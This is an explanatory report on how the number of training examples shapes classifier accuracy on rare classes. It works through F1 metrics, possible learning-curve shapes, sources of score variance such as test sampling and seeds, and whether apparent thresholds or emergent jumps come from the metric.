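# How the number of training examples affects model accuracy on rare classes

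## Rare classes, training counts and the possible shapes of the curve

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, and most classifiers now learn from examples. The categories almost never have equal numbers of examples. A few have most of them, and accuracy on the rest is usually lower and varies far more. Generative models, which produce text or images, have a similar weakness with facts, people and artistic styles that are rare in their training data. Researchers disagree about how accuracy changes as the number of examples grows. Some report that it stays low until a category has enough examples, then rises and levels off, while others find a steady gain for every tenfold increase. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to collect fifty more examples of a rare disease or five thousand.

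In diagnosis coding, for example, hospitals attach codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to each patient's discharge summary, and a model can learn the task from summaries labelled by human coders. Suppose the training data hold 20,000 summaries with the code for high blood pressure and 12 with the code for some uncommon condition. Both numbers are realistic. For MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital records, *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) reports 3,312 possibly missed cases of the hypertension code, or 16%, which implies about 20,700 recorded cases. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023) reports that in the larger MIMIC-IV, half of the codes from the older ICD-9 edition label at most twelve summaries each, and half of the ICD-10 codes label at most three.

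### Counts, shares and the long tail

Each diagnosis code is a class, a category that the model must recognise or produce. A class's training count, written n below, is its number of training examples, which is 20,000 for the first code and 12 for the second. Its training share is the fraction of all training data that belongs to it, so in a set of 100,000 summaries the two codes have shares of 20% and 0.012%. A class's test count is the number of evaluation examples used to score it.

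Data have a long tail when a few classes are common and many are rare. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, add that the tail classes, though individually small, have a very significant combined influence. MIMIC-IV has a long tail. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ICD Codes*, counted 11,279 ICD-10 codes with one to ten training occurrences and only 444 with more than 500.

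Papers differ widely in how many training examples a "rare" class can have, so a claim about rare classes means little without the count. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, call a diagnosis code rare if it occurs at most 100 times in the training data. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025), a paper on image recognition, the group of rarest classes has fewer than 20 images per class on most datasets but fewer than 200 on one. The "tail" codes in *ShifaMind* (2026), another diagnosis-coding system, have at least 9,435 admissions each, because its data include only the 50 most common codes.

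The count and share of a rare class can change independently as the training set grows. If the set grows a hundredfold with the same mix of patients, the uncommon code has 1,200 examples but still makes up 0.012% of the data. If all the added summaries lack the code, the count stays at 12 while the share falls to 0.00012%. The evidence is mixed on which of the two determines accuracy. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) reports that even a very lopsided ratio of common to rare examples does little harm if the classes are well separated and each has enough examples, which suggests that the count matters more. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. When the biographies made up 20% of the mix, the model recalled almost none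 of them even though each had appeared about 3,000 times, which suggests that the share matters more. The two results can both be right. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model with limited capacity does best to use it on the web text, and this constraint may not apply to a classifier with capacity to spare.

"Frequency" also means different things at different stages of training. In fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns one task, it normally means the number of labelled examples. In pretraining, the long first stage on general text or images, nobody has labelled the facts or objects, so researchers count mentions:

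- Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count the documents that contain the entities from both a question and its answer.
- Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, count image–caption pairs in which a concept turns up both in the caption and, according to an automatic tagger, in the picture.
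- Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, add up every variant of a name. In the pretraining text of the open language model OLMo-2 they find China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times.

Luxembourg is their example of an infrequent entity, yet it has several hundred times as many mentions as the hypertension code has patients in MIMIC-III. The units also differ in quality. A document can name both France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital of France, whereas a labelled summary is always an example of its code, barring coding errors. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey this work in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and find no single agreed definition of long-tail knowledge.

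### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the test set holds 10 summaries with the uncommon code. The model assigns the code to 5 summaries, and 3 of those assignments are right. Precision, the share of predictions that are right, is 3/5 = 0.6. Recall, the share of true cases found, is 3/10 = 0.3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.4

The harmonic mean lies nearer the lower value, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by assigning the code to everybody, or only to the one patient who is beyond doubt. F1 can also be calculated as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), using the counts of true positives (TP, 3), false positives (FP, 2) and false negatives, or missed cases (FN, 7). Correctly identifying one of the missed cases would have raised F1 from 0.4 to 0.5. Because a single patient can change the score this much, there is good reason to report the test count beside it.

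Two common figures summarize a system's performance across thousands of classes. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes and computes one F1 from the totals. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class and takes the plain average. Suppose the test set also holds 1,000 summaries with the hypertension code, and the model finds 900 of them with 100 false alarms. F1 for that code is 0.9. If the model never outputs the uncommon code, F1 for that code is 0. The pooled counts are then 900 true positives, 100 false positives and 110 misses, so micro-F1 is 1,800/2,010, or 0.896. Macro-F1 over the two codes is 0.45. If the model instead got all ten uncommon cases right with no false alarms, micro-F1 would rise only to 0.901, while macro-F1 would rise to 0.95.

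In practice, micro-F1 can be much higher than macro-F1. A language model that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned to write out ICD-10 codes reached a micro-F1 of 58.2 and a macro-F1 of 11.0, on a scale of 100. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a news classifier that always predicted the same common label and scored 41.6 and 10.9. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) shows that micro-F1 equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label, because each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another.

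The name macro-F1 is ambiguous because two formulas share it, as Opitz and Burst (2019) point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first, then computes F1 from those averages. If one of two classes has perfect precision and almost no recall, and the other has almost no precision and perfect recall, the first formula gives nearly 0 and the second about 0.5.

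Precision depends on how common a class is in the test set, and macro-F1 is therefore affected by class frequencies too, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024). Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 summaries and, for every code, finds 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other summaries. A code with 1,000 true cases gets an F1 of 0.88, while a code with 10 gets 0.57 because it has about 10 false alarms and only 8 correct hits, even though the model is equally good at detecting both. Classes that are rare in training are usually rare in testing too, so part of the slope in a plot of F1 against class frequency can come from the metric alone.

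### Five candidate shapes

The curve plots the score s against the training count n. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to such curves and conclude that no universal model exists. Their n is the size of the whole training set, whereas here it is the count for one class. They also warn that many authors use "learning curve" for a plot against passes over the same data. Repeated passes do not increase n, so processing twelve summaries four times still gives an n of 12.

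Five shapes cover most of what researchers claim about rare classes:

- **Linear in n:** s = a + bn. Every example adds the same amount.
- **Linear in log n, the log-linear trend:** s = a + b log10(n). Every tenfold increase adds the same amount.
- **Smoothly saturating:** s = c − a·e^(−bn), or the power law s = c − a·n^(−b). The score approaches a ceiling c ever more slowly.
- **A step:** s is low for n below some n₀ and high from n₀ on.
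- **A rise followed by a plateau:** s = a + b log10(n) up to some n₁, and constant from there.

With invented but plausible constants they give these scores:

| Shape | Formula | n = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in n | 0.2 + 0.00008n | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Linear in log n | 0.2 + 0.2 log10(n) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Saturating, exponential | 0.9 − 0.7e^(−n/300) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
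| Saturating, power law | 0.9 − 0.7n^(−0.3) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Step | 0.2 below n = 300, then 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rise, then plateau | 0.2 + 0.35 log10(n) to n = 100, then 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The possible shapes are not sharply distinct. A log-linear trend cannot continue indefinitely, because F1 has a maximum of 1. For the hypertension code, which has 20,000 examples, the formula in the table already gives 1.06. Viering and Loog call the logarithmic form suspect for this reason. It can describe part of the curve, but the curve must bend somewhere beyond that part. A power law with a small exponent b is also almost log-linear over a moderate range, since n^(−b) is close to 1 − b ln(n) while b ln(n) is small.

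A step can be treated as the extreme case of a gradual curve. One formula in Viering and Loog's list amounts to s = a + (c − a)·n^d / (n₀^d + n^d), which rises from a floor a to a ceiling c and is halfway up at n₀. The exponent d sets how abrupt the rise is. With d = 1, the count must grow 81-fold to take the score from 10% to 90% of the way up. With d = 4, a threefold increase is enough, and as d grows further the curve approaches a step. Whether a class "has a threshold" therefore depends partly on how steep a rise must be to count as one.

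### Two meanings of "threshold"

Gu and colleagues use "threshold" for the point where learning starts: below a certain share of biographies in the mix, recall stays near zero, and above it recall climbs fast. Chan and colleagues use "critical density" of task examples in the same sense. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a "frequency threshold effect" for diagnosis codes, but there the term means something close to the opposite, the point where improvement stops. Scores vary widely among categories with few examples and cluster near the top among those with many, and examples beyond a sufficient number are not guaranteed to raise scores further.

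In a step, the score starts and stops improving at the same number of examples. The last row of the table has only a stopping point, because every example helps up to 100. It is safer to use "threshold effect" only for a score that stays near its floor and then rises abruptly, and to call the range where further examples no longer help noticeably a plateau. By these definitions, Cook and colleagues describe a plateau.

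### What the axis does to the curve

In the log-linear row, F1 = 0.2 + 0.2 log10(n), so the scores at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same 0.2, so the formula has no threshold and the points form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 10,000, F1 climbs from 0.2 to 0.6, half of its total gain, within the first 1% of the width, and the last 0.2 takes up nine tenths of it. The curve rises steeply and then nearly flattens, which can be mistaken for a threshold at about 100 examples.

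The curve flattens in the sense that each additional example adds less to F1. The eleventh example adds about 0.008, and the 1,001st adds about 0.00009. Someone who pays for each label may reasonably stop there. But the trend has no plateau, because going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples would still add as much to F1 as going from 1 to 10.

Viering and Loog suggest a logarithmic axis because an ordinary one can hide small but real gains. However, a logarithmic axis can also make a curve appear to have a threshold when it has none. The exponential curve in the table rises fastest at the first example and slows steadily after that. In tenfold steps, though, it reads 0.20, 0.22, 0.40, 0.88, 0.90, so it looks flat at first, then jumps and levels off. The straight line looks even more abrupt, with almost no gain until 1,000 examples and then a large jump. A jump on a logarithmic axis is therefore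 weak evidence of a threshold until someone has compared it with these smoother formulas.

The vertical scale can produce the same illusion. Novikov (2026) notes in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that marking each answer right or wrong against a fixed error limit can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one. This can happen in diagnosis coding. Under exact matching, a model scores zero until the whole code is correct, even if its guesses have moved from the wrong chapter of the ICD to the right chapter, and then to the right group of diseases. Gu and colleagues checked whether this effect explained their own result and found the same jumps in the validation loss, a continuous measure of prediction error.

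## Why scores on rare classes vary so much

Two diagnosis codes with the same number of training examples can have very different scores, and the differences tend to be largest among codes with few examples. Part of this spread exists because some diseases are easier to recognise in a discharge summary than others. The rest is due to chance, which affects which patients are in the training and test sets, and to the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

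### The variance as a sum of four parts

Recall is the easiest score to analyse because it depends only on the true cases of one class. Take a group of classes that all have training count n and test count m. Let p be the true recall of one trained model on one class, meaning its recall on an unlimited supply of new cases, and let R be its recall on the m test cases. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability theory, then gives

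Var(R) = V_difficulty + V_draw + V_seed + E[p(1 − p)]/m

- **V_difficulty** is the variance between classes in their average recall over all the training samples and seeds they could have had.
- **V_draw** is the variance in one class's recall, averaged over seeds, from one sample of training examples to another.
- **V_seed** is the variance between seeds when the training examples stay the same.
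- **E[p(1 − p)]/m** is the test-sampling part, where E stands for the average over classes and models.

The sum is exact if the test cases are independent of one another and of the training data. Hospital records can break this assumption, since ten summaries of the same patient carry less information than summaries of ten patients. The sum also depends on how each variance is defined. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time while holding the others fixed, and warn that variances measured this way do not add up to the total. A seed that works well with one training sample may work badly with another. The formula here includes this interaction between seed and sample in V_seed, which is averaged over training samples.

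### Few test cases

A model with true recall p finds each test case of the rare class with probability p. Each case counts as 1 if found and 0 if missed, with variance p(1 − p). Measured recall is the average over m independent cases, so its variance is p(1 − p)/m and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m). With a true recall of 0.8, the standard error is 0.126 on 10 test cases, 0.04 on 100 and 0.013 on 1,000. Bouthillier and colleagues resampled the data of three classification tasks and found that the spread matched this binomial formula well.

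In practice p is unknown, so the usual 95% interval uses the observed recall in its place and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For 8 cases found out of 10, that gives 0.55 to 1.05, which includes impossible values. For 10 out of 10, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's recall. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) lists both faults, which it calls overshoot and degeneracy, among the weaknesses of the intervals in the literature, and adds that most studies report no interval for F1.

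The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed recall r, with the standard error calculated from p instead of r. Solving for p gives the two ends:

[r + z²/(2m) ± z·√(r(1 − r)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96

For 8 out of 10, the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so a model with this score might miss anywhere from about 6% to about half of all patients. For 10 out of 10, the lower end is 0.72, and for 3 out of 3, it is 0.44.

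### Why F1 is harder than recall

F1 also depends on false positives, and these come from the rest of the test set, which may be a thousand times larger than the rare class. The code with an F1 of 0.57 in the earlier example had eight hits, two misses and about ten false positives. If 2,000 test summaries have a similar but more common code, mistaking 0.5% of them for the rare one is enough to produce all ten.

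The number of false alarms also varies by chance. If ten are expected, a new test set of the same size will have between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. Across that range, F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.47, even if the model finds exactly eight of the ten true cases each time. Small changes in the model can also change F1 a lot. If the false-alarm rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of correct decisions about this code falls by a tenth of a percentage point, but F1 falls from 0.57 to 0.42.

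There is an approximate formula for the sampling variance of F1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives its ingredients from the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed. They simplify to

Var(F1) ≈ F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the example, the standard error of F1 is 0.11. With eight hits, two false positives and two misses, it would be 0.098, lower than the 0.126 for recall, so F1 is not always noisier than recall. F1 is still harder to judge because its uncertainty depends on the number of false positives as well as the test count. The formula is also unreliable for rare classes, since it gives a variance of zero whenever F1 is 0 or 1. The paper's full title advises against such methods below a few hundred data points.

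### Training and test counts rise together

Researchers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so a rare class has few examples in both. With a 95/5 split, a class with 10 test cases has about 190 training cases. The table shows what happens if the model's true recall is 0.7 for every class.

| Training count | Test count | Standard error of recall | Range of about 95% of scores | Chance of a perfect score |
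|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 or 1 | 70% |
| 57 | 3 | 0.26 | 0 to 1 | 34% |
| 190 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.40 to 1 | 3% |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.61 to 0.79 | practically none |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.73 | practically none |

A plot of recall against training count fans out towards the left even if the training count has no effect on true recall. If 1,000 rare classes each have a true recall of 0.7 and three test cases, about 343 will score 1, 441 will score 0.67, 189 will score 0.33 and 27 will score 0. The spread looks even wider because there are many more rare classes than common ones, so more of them get extreme scores. The classes with the highest and lowest scores will both be mostly rare. It is also easy to mistake the narrowing of the spread for a threshold in the number of training examples.

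The number of test cases for a rare class depends on chance. Under a random 95/5 split, a class with 60 cases has three test cases on average, but about 5% of such classes have none. In MIMIC-IV, half of the ICD-9 codes label at most twelve summaries, and a random 5% test set would miss a code with twelve summaries 54% of the time. Recall is undefined for codes without test cases, so they disappear from the plot unless the evaluation software records their recall as zero, which creates a false cluster at the bottom.

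### Which training examples, and which seed

A small training sample may leave out much of what a class looks like. *Fair Comparison* (Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of blue jays in six poses, more than five training images could cover. A second sample of the same size would leave out different poses and produce a different model.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, measured how much such choices matter when only 1,000 examples have labels. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on seven text-classification datasets, trying ten settings of each random factor under each of 100 combinations of the other factors. Their importance score is the standard deviation due to one factor minus the standard deviation due to all the others together, divided by the overall standard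 deviation. The score averaged 0.34 for the choice of which examples to label and 0.52 for the split into training and test data, so each changed macro-F1 more than all the other factors combined. On datasets with more than two classes, the score for the order of the examples averaged −0.14. The score for the starting weights averaged −0.30 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa.

Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar ranking in five tasks on images, text and molecules. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. However, resampling and re-splitting change the test cases as well as the training cases. The binomial formula fit well, which suggests that much of the "data" variance came from the limited test set. These experiments show that data choices matter more than the seed on average, but they do not measure V_draw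 alone.

The random seed can still be the main source of variation in particular cases. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The standard deviation across seeds, which the paper calls a variance although its formula includes a square root, was 0.07 percentage points for detecting duplicate questions (QQP) and 0.24 for yes/no questions (BoolQ), but 12.8 for choosing causes and effects (COPA) and 18.2 for the SuperGLUE version of a task on logical entailment (RTE). On RTE, two models that differed only in their seed gave the same answer to 72% of the items. Scores tended to vary less on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

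Larger models can have the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and then repeated one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item test. The 7.7-point range was wider than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. The only effect on accuracy that held up was a 6.9-point difference between recipes, which they had estimated from 15 separately trained models. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

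Some of the difference in test accuracy between training runs is due to chance rather than model quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. Jordan estimates the variance in true accuracy by subtracting the variance that independent errors on individual images would cause, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.03 points. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) makes a similar correction to the loss of a small language model.

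The correction matters less when training is unstable. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset of paraphrases. The correction reduced the estimated standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.21 points for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one. Zhou and colleagues' largest spreads also come from fine-tuning a large BERT-family model, so they are probably mostly real.

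### Seed variance for single classes

Most seed studies report one score per task, and averaging over many classes hides how much each class's score varies. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which tests models on recognising infrastructure in satellite data, reports standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.029 in macro-F1 across three fine-tuning runs. The F1 of a single class may vary several times as much, because gains in some classes cancel losses in others when the scores are averaged.

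In part of their test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked models to label statements as true, false or unknown. Changing the seed cut one model's recall on the true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not affect the other two classes. They attribute the drop to a shift in the model's preference between "true" and "unknown", not to a loss of ability.

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared per-class accuracy with overall accuracy across ten runs. The standard deviation for the least stable class was four times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100. Much of this difference arises because each class has only a fraction of the test images. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 of the 10,000, so independent errors alone would make a typical class's standard deviation about ten times that of overall accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the factor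 would be 3.2. Only the excess over these factors needs another explanation, and part of it comes from picking out the least stable class.

The same study links instability to rarity. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, men with the attribute the model had to detect made up 0.8% of the training data, and the standard deviation of the miss rate was 4.6 times as large for men as for the whole dataset. If such men are equally rare in the test images, their small number there also contributes to this figure. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism that does not depend on the number of test images. Predictions for under-represented groups were less certain, and the last examples used in training shifted them more than earlier ones did. Changing the order of the examples changed the gap between groups a lot,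 whereas changing the starting weights had little effect.

There is little recent evidence at this level of detail. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) comes close, using three seeds and scoring 34 grammatical phenomena separately under 96 configurations. The median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.02 on a learning score based on accuracy, but the gap exceeded 0.16 in a tenth of the cases. The few phenomena with large gaps also tended to have low accuracy.

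### Real differences in difficulty

Gwilliam and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise 200 bird species, and their figures allow a rough breakdown of the variance in accuracy. Accuracy per species had a standard deviation of 0.154 across all species and runs, but only 0.040 between runs for the same species. Differences between runs therefore made up about 7% of the variance (0.040²/0.154²). The standard test set has about 29 images per species, so chance in the choice of test images accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance, including part of that 7%. Most of the remaining four fifths must be lasting differences between species. The green violetear, for example, looks like no other bird in the dataset, while common and elegant terns are easy to confuse. But all ten networks learned from the same images, so the figures don't show how much of these differences comes from the difficulty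 of the species and how much from luck in the training sample.

Real differences in difficulty between classes can also make scores vary more when there are few training examples. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples each. Some tasks needed a few dozen examples to reach human-level accuracy and others needed thousands. Scores differed most between tasks at small training sizes and tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The study compared whole tasks rather than classes within one task, but scores for classes that differ in difficulty could spread out in the same way.

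The binomial formula helps tell the two kinds of fan apart. Suppose codes with ten test cases have an average recall of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If every code had the same true recall, test sampling alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145. Subtracting the contribution of test sampling from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.145 for true recall, so roughly half of the variance is noise from the test set. The other half comes from difficulty, the training draw and the seed. If nothing remained after the subtraction, the plot would contain no evidence that the codes differ.

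### What the remedies remove

A larger test set reduces only the variation that comes from test sampling, and halving that standard error takes four times as many test cases. A stratified split puts the same fraction of every class into the test set, so with 95% of the data for training and 5% for testing, every class with at least 20 cases has at least one test case. It does not add test cases, so a class with 60 cases still has only three. Giving every class the same number of test cases would keep test sampling from making scores vary more for rarer classes, but using 50 for testing would leave the 60-case class with only ten for training. It would also make rare classes more common in the test set than in reality, which raises their precision and F1 unless the evaluator reweights the results.

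Repeated splits make better use of rare cases. In 20-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into 20 parts and trains 20 models, each tested on a different part left out of its training data. Each of the 60 cases is tested once, and if the true recall is 0.7, the standard error falls from 0.26 to about 0.06. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the models share most of their training data and their errors are correlated. Repeated splits also average over part of V_draw and, if the seed changes each time, over V_seed. For this reason, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible. Repeated splits cannot remove the variation that comes from which 60 patients are in the collection.

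Averaging over k seeds divides V_seed by k and leaves the other parts of the variance unchanged. Similarly, when a language model's answers vary, averaging repeated answers removes the noise from the model but not the noise from the choice of questions (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). If the seed contributes a standard deviation of 0.04 and ten test cases contribute 0.126, the total is 0.133, and averaging ten seeds reduces it only to 0.127. Seeds matter more when comparing two training methods on the same test cases, because the methods then share much of the test noise. By Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, it takes about 11 seeds per method to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

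When retraining is impractical, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much scores fluctuate across the last checkpoints (saved versions of the model) of a single run. Ganesh and colleagues found that such fluctuations were a good proxy for how much their fairness measure varied between runs. Fixing the seed only hides the variance, and it doesn't guarantee identical models, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time. Zhuang and colleagues found that this difference in order alone made accuracy per class vary about as much as changing the seed did.

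Shrinkage moves each class's score towards the average, and moves it further when the class has fewer test cases. Suppose true recall has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across classes. The best weighted average of a class's own score and the mean then gives the class's score a weight of m/(m + 8.3), where m is its number of test cases. This is equivalent to adding 8.3 test cases with average results to every class. A perfect 3 out of 3 becomes 0.78, and a perfect 100 out of 100 becomes 0.98. Shrinkage reduces the typical error and makes classes less likely to top a ranking by luck, but it adds no information about any class. It can also mislead in a study of training counts, because if rare classes really have lower recall, shrinking their scores towards the mean of all classes raises them and flattens the trend being studied. Shrinking towards a fitted curve avoids this problem,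 but makes the results depend partly on the curve's assumed shape.

A confidence interval on macro-F1 shows the uncertainty in the average, not in the score for each class. With 1,000 independent classes, each with a standard error of 0.26, the standard error of the average is only 0.008, so macro-F1 can be precise even when the individual scores are almost meaningless. These intervals are usually calculated with the bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the old one with replacement and recalculates the score each time. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a test of how well models annotate court opinions, does this 10,000 times and states that the resulting intervals do not cover variation between repeated runs of the model. The bootstrap also fails for the rarest classes. If a model found all three test cases of a class, every new test set that contains any of them will show a recall of 1.

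## What learning theory predicts about thresholds and gradual gains

Learning theory gives several possible reasons why a plot of rare-class scores could show a threshold even without sampling noise. Some involve how probabilities are converted into decisions and scores, and others involve the training itself. The theory also explains how many abrupt gains can add up to a gradual one.

### From probabilities to decisions

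A classifier usually computes a probability for every class and outputs the most probable one. Suppose a discharge summary could have either of two codes, and the rarer one is correct. As the number of training examples with the rarer code grows from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the model gives that code a probability of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. The probability rises gradually, but accuracy on this summary jumps from 0 to 1 between 100 and 1,000 examples, because the model outputs the correct code only when its probability exceeds 0.5. The log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, falls gradually from 1.20 to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.36.

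Recall for the whole class usually changes less abruptly, because the correct code's probability crosses 0.5 at different training counts for different summaries. Suppose the log-odds of the correct code (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to its rival's) are normally distributed across summaries, with means at those four values. With a standard deviation of 1, recall is 0.20, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.80. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0, 0.02, 0.98 and 1. The decision rule therefore creates a sharp threshold for a class only if its test cases are about equally hard.

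### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known dispute about such jumps concerns model size, but the reasoning applies equally to the number of training examples. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the choice of metric can create the jump. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer rises from about 0.01 to 0.03, 0.11 and 0.35. Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

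Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens. On a larger test set, the small models, which had seemed to fail completely, did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model rates the right option as most probable. The group also created apparent jumps in image-compressing networks, whose error fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images with an error below a fixed limit.

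Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility of emergent abilities, and they concede that the best metric depends on what people want. A hospital needs the right code, so a jump in exact matches matters to it even if the underlying probability rose gradually. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The strongest counter-evidence is that some jumps persist when the metric changes, as Gu and colleagues' jumps in factual recall did. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that training runs can split into successes and failures even under a continuous loss.

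### The effect of training share

The decision rule also puts rare classes at a disadvantage because they make up a small share of the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a class given the evidence equal its prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under that class than under its rival. A model trained on representative data learns its prior odds from the class shares in that data. If a class has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and one rival has the rest, the model chooses the rare class only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 999 to 1. Two independent findings that are each ten times as common with the rare disease as without it give a ratio of 100 to 1, which raises the disease's probability to just 9%. A third such finding brings the ratio to 1,000 to 1, which is barely enough. For the uncommon code with 12 cases in 100,000 summaries, a model making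 a yes/no decision needs a ratio of more than 8,332 to 1 to answer yes.

Changing the ratio of common to rare examples can produce either a gradual trend or an apparent threshold in recall for the rare class, even if the model has already learned the distribution of each class exactly. Suppose a single measurement distinguishes two classes and is normally distributed in each, with a standard deviation of 1. If the means are d apart and the other class is R times as common as the rare one, such a model's recall for the rare class is Φ(d/2 − ln(R)/d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

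| Rival cases per rare case (R) | Recall if d = 3 | Recall if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Recall looks close to log-linear in the training share when the evidence is strong (d = 3), but appears to have a threshold between R = 10 and R = 1 when the evidence is weak (d = 1).

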